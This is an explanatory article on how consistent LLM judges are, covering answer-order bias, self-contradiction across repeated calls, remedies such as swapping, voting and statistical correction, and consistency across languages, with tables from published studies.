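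Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 of the 1,000 summary pairs. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a flip rate of 12.3% for the same model. The prompts and tasks both differed, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but a low flip rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low one in another. A developer has to run the swap test with the prompt and the kind of answers that the judge will be given in use. Norman and colleagues tested only in English, and order effects may differ in other languages.

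### Contradictory preferences

A judge can pick the same answer from every pair regardless of order and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking fits these three verdicts. If a developer uses such a judge to pick the best of three answers by knockout, the winner is whichever answer sits out the first round.

Chance or position bias alone can produce cycles like this. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three answers. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce one if each pair appears in only one order, with A before B, B before C and C before A.

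Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE to look for both kinds of contradiction without human labels. Its 650 questions come from RewardBench 2 and real chatbot conversations. Each question has six answers, and the judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to what a judge faces in best-of-N sampling. A full run on one set takes 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7 with a cheap model.

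SAGE gives two scores, and lower is better for both. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge prefers answer *i* when it is listed before answer *j*, −1 if it prefers *j*, and 0 for a tie. Intra-pair instability (IPI) for one question is

IPI = (1/15) Σ 1[*y*ᵢⱼ ≠ −*y*ⱼᵢ],

summed over the 15 pairs. This is simply the order flip rate. The second score, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose a judge never flips but has one cycle among three answers. Its IPI is 0 and its TOV is 2, because reversing one preference removes the cycle and each preference accounts for two verdicts.

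Feng and colleagues tested 13 judges, all released in 2025 or earlier, and a group of people:

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 1.33 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.126 | 0.388 | 1.92 | 6.08 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 2.49 | 7.76 |
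| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Human annotators | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Even the best judge changed its verdict on a quarter of the hard pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. The result barely changed when the team retested one judge with answers from a different model, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from the style of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The TOV scores are a much weaker measure of cycles than the name suggests. Every flipped pair contains two verdicts that no ranking can satisfy together, so TOV is always at least 15 times IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, flips account for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes. Across all 13 judges and both sets, they account for at least 89%, so these judges mostly contradicted themselves on single pairs. The largest remainder, for DeepSeek V3.1, is about 0.86 verdicts per question, which is less than half of one reversed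 preference. To measure cycles separately, a tester could count them among only the pairs with consistent verdicts.

Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to judges changing their criteria from one pair to the next. When they had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. These drops support the explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

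### Can a test without labels establish quality?

Feng and colleagues argue that SAGE can replace a test of accuracy. Contradictory verdicts can't all be correct, so if the answers have a true ranking, the number of wrong verdicts is at least the TOV. The scores also correlated with error rates on labelled tests. Across the 13 judges, the rank correlation for IPI was 0.89 on questions from RewardBench 2 and 0.80 on a set of pairs from the LLMBar benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing.

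The first argument gives only a minimum, which can be zero even for a bad judge. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer never changes its choice when the order is swapped, and it never produces a cycle because answers can be ranked by length. It would score zero on both measures, which is the best possible result.

The correlations don't remove this problem. The 13 judges range from small open models to the leading models of 2025, and a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. That makes SAGE an easy way to screen unfamiliar general-purpose models, but it doesn't show that making one judge more consistent will also make it more accurate. In Jwa and colleagues' GPT-4.1 results, consistency rose by 13 points while accuracy was lower. A high IPI or TOV is good evidence against a judge, but confirming that a judge with low scores is accurate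 requires labels.

The human scores also need caution, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, to stop anyone from remembering an earlier choice. The human IPI therefore includes ordinary disagreement between two people, while each model's IPI compares the model with itself. This weakens the paper's conclusion that the human scores prove human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. A fair comparison would have one person judge both orders some weeks apart, or two different models judge one order each.

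### Calling a flipped pair a tie

Zheng and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdict flipped. This rule doubles the number of calls, but it prevents a judge from deciding a comparison purely by position.

The rule doesn't make the judge more accurate. If each resulting tie earns half a point, the score is *s* + (1 − *c*)/2, which equals the judge's original accuracy *a*. If the tester drops the ties instead, accuracy becomes *s*/*c*. In the 100-pair example, dropping them raises the figure from 85% to 94%, even though the judge's verdicts are the same. Testers who drop ties should therefore report the share of pairs they dropped.

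Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) object in *JudgeLM* that the rule doubles the cost and leaves the judge no more reliable. That is a fair criticism of the judge, but knowing which verdicts to distrust has some value in an evaluation. The number of verdicts lost depends on the bias. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the news summaries, the rule would leave fewer than 100 of 1,000 pairs with a winner. The rule also records a biased verdict the same way as a real tie, and it can't detect an error the judge makes in both orders.

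### Averaging the two orders

If the judge returns only a verdict, averaging over both orders gives each answer half a win when the verdict flips, which is the same as counting the pair as a tie. Averaging is more useful when the judge's probability for each verdict is also available. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second. The verdicts contradict each other, but the average is 0.6, so A wins narrowly.

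*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares judging by average probabilities with judging by the most likely verdict, using both answer orders for each method. When the judges wrote out their reasoning, using average probabilities raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.9% to 74.2%, but raised GPT-4o's only from 88.4% to 88.6%. The method needs two calls and access to the probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not offer.

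Zheng and colleagues also suggest judging each pair only once, in a random order, which takes fewer calls. Over many pairs, neither system gets the favoured position more often, so the bias doesn't systematically help either. Individual verdicts are still just as biased, which matters if they are used to choose an answer to show a user or as a training signal. With only one call per pair, the tester also can't see which verdicts would change if the order were swapped.

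A developer could also avoid order effects by having the judge score each answer separately, but this can change the verdicts far more than swapping the order does. Feng and colleagues found that the answer with the higher separate score also won the pairwise comparison in only 46% to 78% of the easy pairs, depending on the judge, and 20% to 42% of the hard ones.

### Training on swapped pairs

Zhu and colleagues trained their own judges on verdicts that GPT-4 had given on 100,000 questions. They swapped the order of the two answers in training examples, and swapped GPT-4's scores to match. This trains the judge to favor the better answer in either position. The method requires data collection and training at the start, but each later comparison needs only one call. Only developers who can train the judge can use it.

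Swapping the answers in a training example keeps the same answer marked as better, even if that label is wrong. If GPT-4 chose an answer because it came first, the new judge learns to choose that answer in both positions. This training can turn a verdict that changed with the order into a consistent error, so the new judge needs an accuracy check against labels that didn't come from GPT-4.

A few worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without training. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency on the near-identical answers from 65.0% to 77.5% with three examples, but the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive. They kept the shorter prompt, partly because they couldn't tell whether the examples had introduced new biases.

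Five of the six specially trained judges that Feng and colleagues tested on SAGE were more consistent on its hard set than the models they started from, and one was less consistent. The best, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, still changed its verdict on 44% of the pairs when the answers were swapped.

### Statistical correction

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, leave the judge alone and estimate its position bias from the data. Their method ranks systems, such as the chatbots on a leaderboard. Each judge *k* has a score *s* for every system and one position term *b*ₖ, and the log-odds that it prefers system *i* to system *j* are

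*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b*ₖ when *i*'s answer comes first, and *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *b*ₖ when it comes second.

Dropping *b*ₖ after fitting the model gives the preference without the position effect. Averaging the two orders also removes the position effect, but it understates the better system's lead. If system *i* has an advantage of 1 and the position term is 2, the judge prefers *i* with a probability of 0.95 in one order and 0.27 in the other. The average is 0.61, but without the position effect the probability would be 0.73.

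The method also doesn't need every pair in both orders. Comparisons with A before B, B before C and C before A can be enough, because adding the three results cancels the differences between the systems and leaves three times the position term. The method can therefore correct existing data in which the orders are unbalanced.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of human preferences. They then reversed the order of the answers in only 5% of the comparisons given to five order-sensitive judges. This made simple pooling of the verdicts much worse at predicting human votes, and adding eight simulated judges that chose by position alone made it worse still. DIAL's predictions stayed stable in both cases.

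Removing the position effect shows what the judge prefers, which may still differ from what people prefer. DIAL therefore uses a smaller set of human votes to adjust the ranking. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 systems, a standard ranking from human votes alone needed at least 800 votes before the calculation worked in every trial. DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out human rankings with fewer votes, because DIAL also used the judges' answers.

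DIAL needs a large collection of verdicts, some human labels and a model whose assumptions may not hold. It gives each judge a single position term for all pairs, although flip rates for the same judge can triple between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Cai and colleagues leave ties and more complex position effects to future work. DIAL also produces a corrected ranking of systems, so a developer choosing between two particular answers still has to decide what to do when the judge's verdict flips.

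## Asking the same judge the same question again

A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. To measure how often this happens, a tester sends the prompt several times, with the answers in the same order, and compares the verdicts. The rate of disagreement shows how much a single verdict depends on chance, and it provides a baseline for interpreting an order flip rate.

### Why identical calls give different verdicts

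A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score *z*, called a logit, for every possible token. The serving software turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and one has a logit 2 points higher, that token's probability is 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest logit. A judge that writes out its reasoning samples hundreds of tokens before it reaches a verdict, and one different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

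*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures, but the responses were easy to rank because they came from three widely spaced levels.

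The spread at temperature 0 is small but not zero, because servers add a second source of variation. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses its order of addition to suit the shape of the calculation. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits in different batches, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that the calculation can be repeatable for any one batch. But users can't control which other requests are in the batch.

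*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrated the effect with one prompt and Qwen3-8B at temperature 0. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output first differed from the original at the 58th token. It stayed the same in the larger batches, so the test shows that such changes happen but not how often.

Developers who host their own judge can remove most of this variation. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 32-bit arithmetic made accuracy nearly identical across 12 hardware and batch settings. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software whose results don't depend on the batch, but which runs about 34% slower on average. Users of a commercial service often have neither option. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and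 colleagues (2026) set GPT-4o mini to temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and its scores still varied over ten runs.

### Repeat flip rate and test–retest reliability

The repeat flip rate is the share of repeated calls on one item that disagree with the majority verdict. If *N* calls return *n*_A verdicts for A, *n*_B for B and *n*_tie ties, then

repeat flip rate = 1 − max(*n*_A, *n*_B, *n*_tie)/*N*.

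Seven votes for A and three for B give a rate of 30%. The rate can't exceed 50% with two possible verdicts, or 67% with three.

Some studies instead count the pairs of calls that disagree. Ten calls form 45 pairs, and in a seven-to-three split 21 of them disagree, which is 47%. If the repeat flip rate is *m* and there are two possible verdicts, two new calls disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). For small *m* this is nearly 2*m*, so counting pairs makes the same judge look about twice as noisy.

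Test–retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it judges the same items again. Researchers often calculate it as Krippendorff's alpha, treating each run as a separate rater. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so it also depends on the mix of verdicts. If two runs disagree on 5% of the items, alpha is about 0.90 when the judge picks A and B equally often, but about 0.72 when it picks one of them 90% of the time.

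Norman and colleagues define test–retest reliability as alpha over three to five runs, with caching switched off so that the provider can't return a stored answer. But the values they report match raw agreement, not alpha. Ten of their judges had three runs per item. With two possible verdicts, three runs that disagree always split two to one, so one call in three differs from the majority and two pairs in three disagree. Raw agreement between runs is then one minus twice the repeat flip rate (the share of calls that differ from the majority), and the reported values are within 0.003 of that for all ten judges. Alpha could equal raw agreement only if chance disagreement were 100%, which is impossible with two or three labels. A reported 0.95 therefore seems to mean that two runs disagreed on 5% of the items.

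### How often judges contradict themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. The benchmarks included MT-Bench and SummaC, which tests whether a summary is consistent with its source. The table gives alpha between a judge's own runs and, in the last column, alpha between the judge and people.

| Judge | Own runs, SummaC | Own runs, MT-Bench | With people, MT-Bench |
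|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Even Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench items. Stability also depended on which quality the judges were scoring. On SummEval, where judges rate summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly stable on coherence and factual consistency but very unstable on fluency, a difference that one overall reliability figure would hide.

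*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer items and many more calls. Each of its 29 questions had two good answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so the results describe a hard case. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the two answers to each question 50 times at temperature 1.

The mean repeat flip rate was 13.6%, but the flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of the questions had a rate above 20%. Most of the unstable questions involved coding, writing or reasoning. The flip rate measures how often one call disagrees with the majority, and two calls disagree with each other more often than that. The question-by-question results imply that two calls would disagree at least 18% of the time, so Yagubyan's estimate from the mean, that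 one verdict in seven would change on a second run, is too low.

Sampling noise does not explain all of these flips, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers from call to call. In this design, a judge that always picked the first answer would have a repeat flip rate close to 50%, but it would never flip if the order were fixed. At temperature 0, the mean rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the servers, but position bias could also explain them if the order still varied in those calls. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0, the rate expected from a judge that followed position alone.

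Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately 50 times on a ten-point scale. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet on many questions the same judge picked the same winner nearly every time. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate differences that barely exist. However, the prompt allowed ties, so the judges were not forced to choose. The scores also averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room to score one answer higher than the other. A side-by-side comparison might have detected small but real differences, but the study had no gold labels to check this.

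*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) isolated the noise by keeping the order of the answers fixed. Four judges compared the answers of ten models with those of a baseline model, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature 0. The table shows how often two runs disagreed.

| Judge | Arena-Hard, 5,000 comparisons | AlpacaEval 2, 8,050 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
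| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two runs of the same comparison disagreed about 40% of the time. As in Yagubyan's test, most verdicts were stable and a minority were close to random.

The amount of noise depends heavily on the test as well as the judge, although Ayyagari describes it as a property of the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with itself on 0.13% of the Arena-Hard comparisons in Ayyagari's main test, on 2.9% in the pilot, which used two closely related models, and on about 6.5% of MT-Bench items in the study by Norman and colleagues. The pilot and the main test used different prompts and pairs, and Ayyagari didn't disable caching, which could have lowered the rates. A published flip rate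 is therefore a poor substitute for repeating calls on the material the judge will evaluate.

Flips on single items may matter little once a tester adds up hundreds of verdicts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs, although two models in the middle of the ranking swapped places in four of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top three differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never flipped, yet its top five differed in at least 36% of pairs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

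Asking the judge the same questions again wouldn't have settled most of the close rankings. On Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's ranking were too close to separate statistically, and Ayyagari found that a perfectly repeatable judge would also have left six unresolved. The main limit was the sample of 500 questions. For a more precise ranking, extra calls are usually better used on new questions. Repeated calls are more useful when each verdict has its own consequence, such as deciding which answer a user sees.

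### Taking a majority vote

The usual remedy for noisy verdicts is to call the judge an odd number of times and keep the majority verdict. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and each call returns the judge's preferred one with probability *p*, independently of the other calls. The probability that a majority of *n* calls returns it is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all *k* greater than *n*/2,

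where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* calls from *n*.

| Calls | *p* = 0.55 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 57% | 78% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 84% | 99% |
| 11 | 63% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Voting helps most when the judge usually, but not always, returns the same verdict. When *p* is close to 0.5, the majority of eleven calls is still often the less likely verdict. The vote count is worth keeping because a six-to-five win is much weaker evidence of the judge's preference than an eleven-to-zero win.

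If the preferred verdict is wrong, voting makes the error more likely. With *p* at 0.7, one call gives the correct answer 30% of the time, a vote over five calls does so 16% of the time, and a vote over eleven 8%. Suppose the preferred verdict is right on 80 of 100 pairs and *p* is 0.7 on all of them. Expected accuracy is 62% with one call, 70% with five and 75% with eleven. More calls can bring it closer to 80% but not above it.

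Position bias grows in the same way if every call uses the same order. Suppose two answers are equally good and a judge picks the one shown first 70% of the time. Over eleven calls in the same order, that answer wins the majority vote 92% of the time. Splitting the calls evenly between the two orders prevents this.

Yagubyan estimated how many calls a vote needs by drawing smaller samples from the 50 calls on each question. One call matched the 50-call majority 86.6% of the time. Three calls were enough for about 90% agreement and eleven for 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 calls to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. Yagubyan calls the verdicts that don't match "incorrect", but the reference was the judge's own majority, so a vote of eleven calls gives a stable verdict but not necessarily a correct one.

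The eleven-call figure is also for calls made at temperature 1 in random order. Yagubyan uses it to recommend at least ten calls at temperature 0, but at that temperature most calls in the same order would return the same verdict and add little to a vote. Two calls instead of ten, one in each order, would expose most of the order effects.

Turning sampling off takes less compute than voting. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the two on SummaC. The figures are balanced accuracy against human labels, and the ± values are standard deviations across the three runs.

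| Judge | One sampled run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

They conclude that turning sampling off makes a judge more repeatable but lowers its agreement with people. Agreement did fall for all three judges, but only by 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the usual difference between one sampled run and the next. The evidence for voting is stronger. Voting raised agreement by 1.2 to 2.5 points over the average run, using three times as many calls. One likely reason is that a vote combines several lines of reasoning, while a judge with sampling off follows only one.

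Numerical scores can be averaged instead of put to a vote. Averaging *k* independent scores divides the variance of the noise by *k* but leaves any bias unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges marked 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000, with at least three calls per essay. Nine judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the nine, gave marks that were on average 189 points below the human scores. Averaging more calls would not have narrowed that gap, though the human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from exam practice websites. Averaging over different judges can cancel some of their separate biases.

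### Consistent judges can be strongly biased

The main objection to this check is that a judge can pass it without reading the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time, as long as the answers stay in the same order.

Norman and colleagues found two repeatable but biased judges that come close to this. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, both the highest in the study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. Both judges exceeded the study's thresholds of 0.95 for reliability and 0.10 for bias. Reliability and position bias measure different things, so a judge can score high on both, though Norman and colleagues call this combination a paradox. Repeating a call keeps the order of the answers fixed, so a preference for one position makes the verdicts more repeatable.

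Setting the two kinds of flip side by side makes the difference clear. The first column below is one minus the reported test–retest reliability.

| Judge, on MT-Bench | Two repeated calls disagree | Verdict changes when the order is swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 11.2% | 18.1% |

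Noise explains almost none of the order flips of Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It could explain all of Claude Opus 4.6's, so that model's 3.8% order flip rate is not evidence that order affects its verdicts. More than half of MiniMax M2.7's order flips could also be noise. Repeated calls would therefore help MiniMax M2.7, but Qwen 3 8B needs calls in both orders. This comparison is less exact if the order flip rates came from majority verdicts, which contain less noise than single calls.

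The study's flip rates suggest that its reported position biases are twice their true size. If so, neither judge's true bias exceeds 0.10. The contrast in the table doesn't depend on that threshold.

Repeated calls also use the same prompt wording. Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing what it asked for and ran both versions on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases, counting each judge separately. Some of those changes may be noise on closely matched pairs, but a judge that seems stable under one prompt could still give a different answer under another.

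Choosing the most repeatable judge can mean choosing a less accurate one. On JudgeBench, two runs of Qwen 3 8B agreed on 97.9% of the items, but its accuracy was 64.5%. Two runs of MiniMax M2.7 agreed on 87.8% of the items, and its accuracy was 86.8%.

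## Comparing a judge across languages and tasks

Norman and colleagues tested their judges only in English, but developers use the same judges on answers in dozens of languages and on tasks unlike those in the test set. A correct answer stays correct in a faithful translation, so a reliable judge should give both versions the same verdict.

The parallel-data test checks whether a judge marks the same answer consistently across languages. The tester takes questions and answers that exist in several languages, has the judge mark each version separately, and calculates Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a rater.

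### Five judges in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran this test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for multilingual use. They used five datasets that together cover 25 languages: reading questions (XQuAD), maths problems (MGSM), translations (WMT23), summaries (WikiLingua) and dialogue (XDailyDialog). The judges marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and in a second run graded it from 1 to 5.

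The paper reports an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 and concludes that LLMs are not yet reliable for multilingual evaluation. Its results table gives lower averages, 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. The grades look worse partly because Fleiss' kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5.

However, every answer in the study was the dataset's reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct". This skews the labels, which lowers kappa even when raw agreement is high. It also makes the raw agreement easy to recover. The share of "correct" verdicts equals the judge's accuracy *a*, so chance agreement is 1 − 2*a*(1 − *a*), and two languages disagree on a share of items equal to

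2*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − κ).

For GPT-3.5 on XQuAD, accuracy was 97.7% and kappa was 0.14. The formula gives a disagreement rate of 2 × 0.977 × 0.023 × 0.86 = 0.039, so judgments in two languages agreed on about 96% of the answers. The table shows the same calculation for other results.

| Judge and dataset | Accuracy | Kappa | Two languages disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, XQuAD | 97.7% | 0.14 | 4% |
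| GPT-4o, XQuAD | 92.0% | 0.37 | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, XQuAD | 79.0% | 0.07 | 31% |
| GPT-4o, WikiLingua | 65.6% | 0.54 | 21% |
| Aya Expanse, MGSM | 56.3% | 0.19 | 40% |
| GPT-3.5, WikiLingua | 56.1% | 0.17 | 41% |

GPT-4o has the highest kappa on XQuAD, but its verdicts changed with the language more than twice as often as GPT-3.5's. Its score of 0.54 on WikiLingua is the highest Fleiss' kappa in the study, yet its verdicts differed between two languages on a fifth of the items.

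Every answer in this design was correct, so every rejection was a mistake, and kappa measures whether a judge makes the same mistakes in each language. When GPT-3.5 rejected an XQuAD answer in one language, it rejected the same answer in another only about 16% of the time. A judge with the same accuracy and a kappa of 1 would be little better, because it would reject the same correct answers in every language.

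The lower rows of the table are more worrying. GPT-3.5 approved 56% of the correct summaries, and its verdicts in two languages matched on 59% of them, compared with 51% expected by chance. Over all 25 combinations of judge and dataset, verdicts in two languages differed on an average of 22% of the items. The study shows large inconsistencies, mainly on maths and summaries and for Llama 3.3 70B on every dataset. Some of the 22% could be noise between calls, so the test needs a baseline from repeated calls in one language, as an order-swap test does.

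A comparison across languages also needs wrong answers. Fu and Liu used only correct answers because wrong answers that match across languages are hard to obtain. A judge that approved everything would therefore have been 100% accurate and perfectly consistent in their study.

### Accuracy, language resources and voting

Fu and Liu found no steady link between accuracy and consistency. For yes-or-no verdicts, the rank correlation between accuracy and kappa across the five judges was 0 on XQuAD, 0.6 on MGSM, −0.5 on WMT23, −0.3 on XDailyDialog and 0.7 on WikiLingua. With only five judges, even 0.7 could easily be due to chance. The skewed labels also link accuracy to kappa, because a more accurate judge has higher chance agreement, which kappa subtracts.

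Consistency was weaker in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. On XQuAD, kappa between a judge's English verdicts and its Spanish or German ones ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On MGSM, kappa between English and Telugu fell as low as 0.002. The judges rejected many of the maths answers, so label skew is a less likely explanation for that result, and a user could infer almost nothing about the Telugu verdict from the English one.

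The paper reports that multilingual training didn't noticeably help, because Aya Expanse's kappas were no better than the other models'. But Aya Expanse's raw disagreement was slightly lower than GPT-4o's, despite its poor result on maths. Its verdicts differed between two languages on an average of 16% of the items, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa in all four comparisons, from 0.25 to 0.32 in one and by 0.015 or less in the others. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) points out that this part of the study used only one judge.

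As a remedy, Fu and Liu propose a majority vote among Llama, Qwen and Aya Expanse. They compare the vote with the least consistent of the three judges on each dataset, and the vote has a higher kappa in eight of ten settings, often by more than 0.1. It has a higher kappa than the most consistent judge in only two settings. Voting therefore gives some protection to a developer who can't test the judges and might pick the worst, but a developer with parallel data would usually get a higher kappa by choosing the best single judge.

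### Learning from disagreement between languages

If a judge makes different mistakes in different languages, its verdict in one language might correct its verdict in another. Fu and Lu (2026) build a judge on this idea in *When Languages Disagree*. The judge translates each item into several languages and marks every version, giving a reason each time. If the verdicts conflict, it reads all of them with their reasons and marks the versions again, for up to three rounds. It stops once more than 80% of the language pairs agree. With four versions, one differing verdict lowers agreement to 50%, so the judge continues until the verdicts are unanimous or the rounds run out.

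This study fixes the main flaw of the earlier one, because half of its answers are wrong. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge, the method raised accuracy on all six tests:

| Test | One pass | Rereading in one language | Comparing languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA, cause and effect | 58.6% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X, common sense | 67.0% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| XStoryCloze, story endings | 74.5% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
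| MMLU-ProX, knowledge | 56.2% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

The gains on the other two tests were about 1.5 points. The middle column shows that part of the benefit comes from a second look in the original language. Stronger judges improved too. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 85.5% to 88.6% on XCOPA and from 92.5% to 95.2% on XStoryCloze.

A plain majority vote over languages did far worse on some tests. On Wino-X it scored 50.4%, where chance is 50%. Poor translations may explain the low scores, since a model with seven billion parameters produced them.

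The reported kappas are less trustworthy than the accuracies. GPT-4.1 was 94.6% accurate on XStoryCloze. Its verdicts in two languages can differ only when one of them is wrong, so they differed on at most 10.8% of the items. With balanced labels, kappa should therefore be at least 0.78, but the reported value is 0.29. All the kappas reported for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are below the minimum calculated this way. The numbers would make sense if Fu and Lu had calculated kappa on whether each verdict was right rather than on the verdicts themselves, which would bring back the skew that balanced labels were meant to remove.

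The paper also tests how much the languages add by counting an item as solved if any one of several verdicts is right. The share of solved items rose faster with verdicts from different languages than with repeated verdicts in one language. Changing the language therefore seems to alter verdicts more than repeating the call does, so not all cross-language disagreement is noise. But four coin tosses per item would solve 94% of the items by this rule, so the result is weak evidence of how much correct information the extra languages add.

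### Safety judgments in six languages

Safety filters could do harm if their verdicts depend on language. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess GPT-4o-mini's responses in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Of the requests, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it gave warnings.

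The study reports both raw agreement between languages and Krippendorff's alpha, which often diverge. On whether the regulated advice was safe, Command A had 98.7% raw agreement but an alpha of 0.09, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 80.0% and 0.58. Command A called under 1% of the responses unsafe, and a response it flagged in one language had only about a 10% chance of being flagged in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 called about 61% unsafe, and a response it flagged had an 84% chance of being flagged in another language. Command A is more predictable overall, but a developer can't rely on it to repeat its rare unsafe verdicts in a second language.

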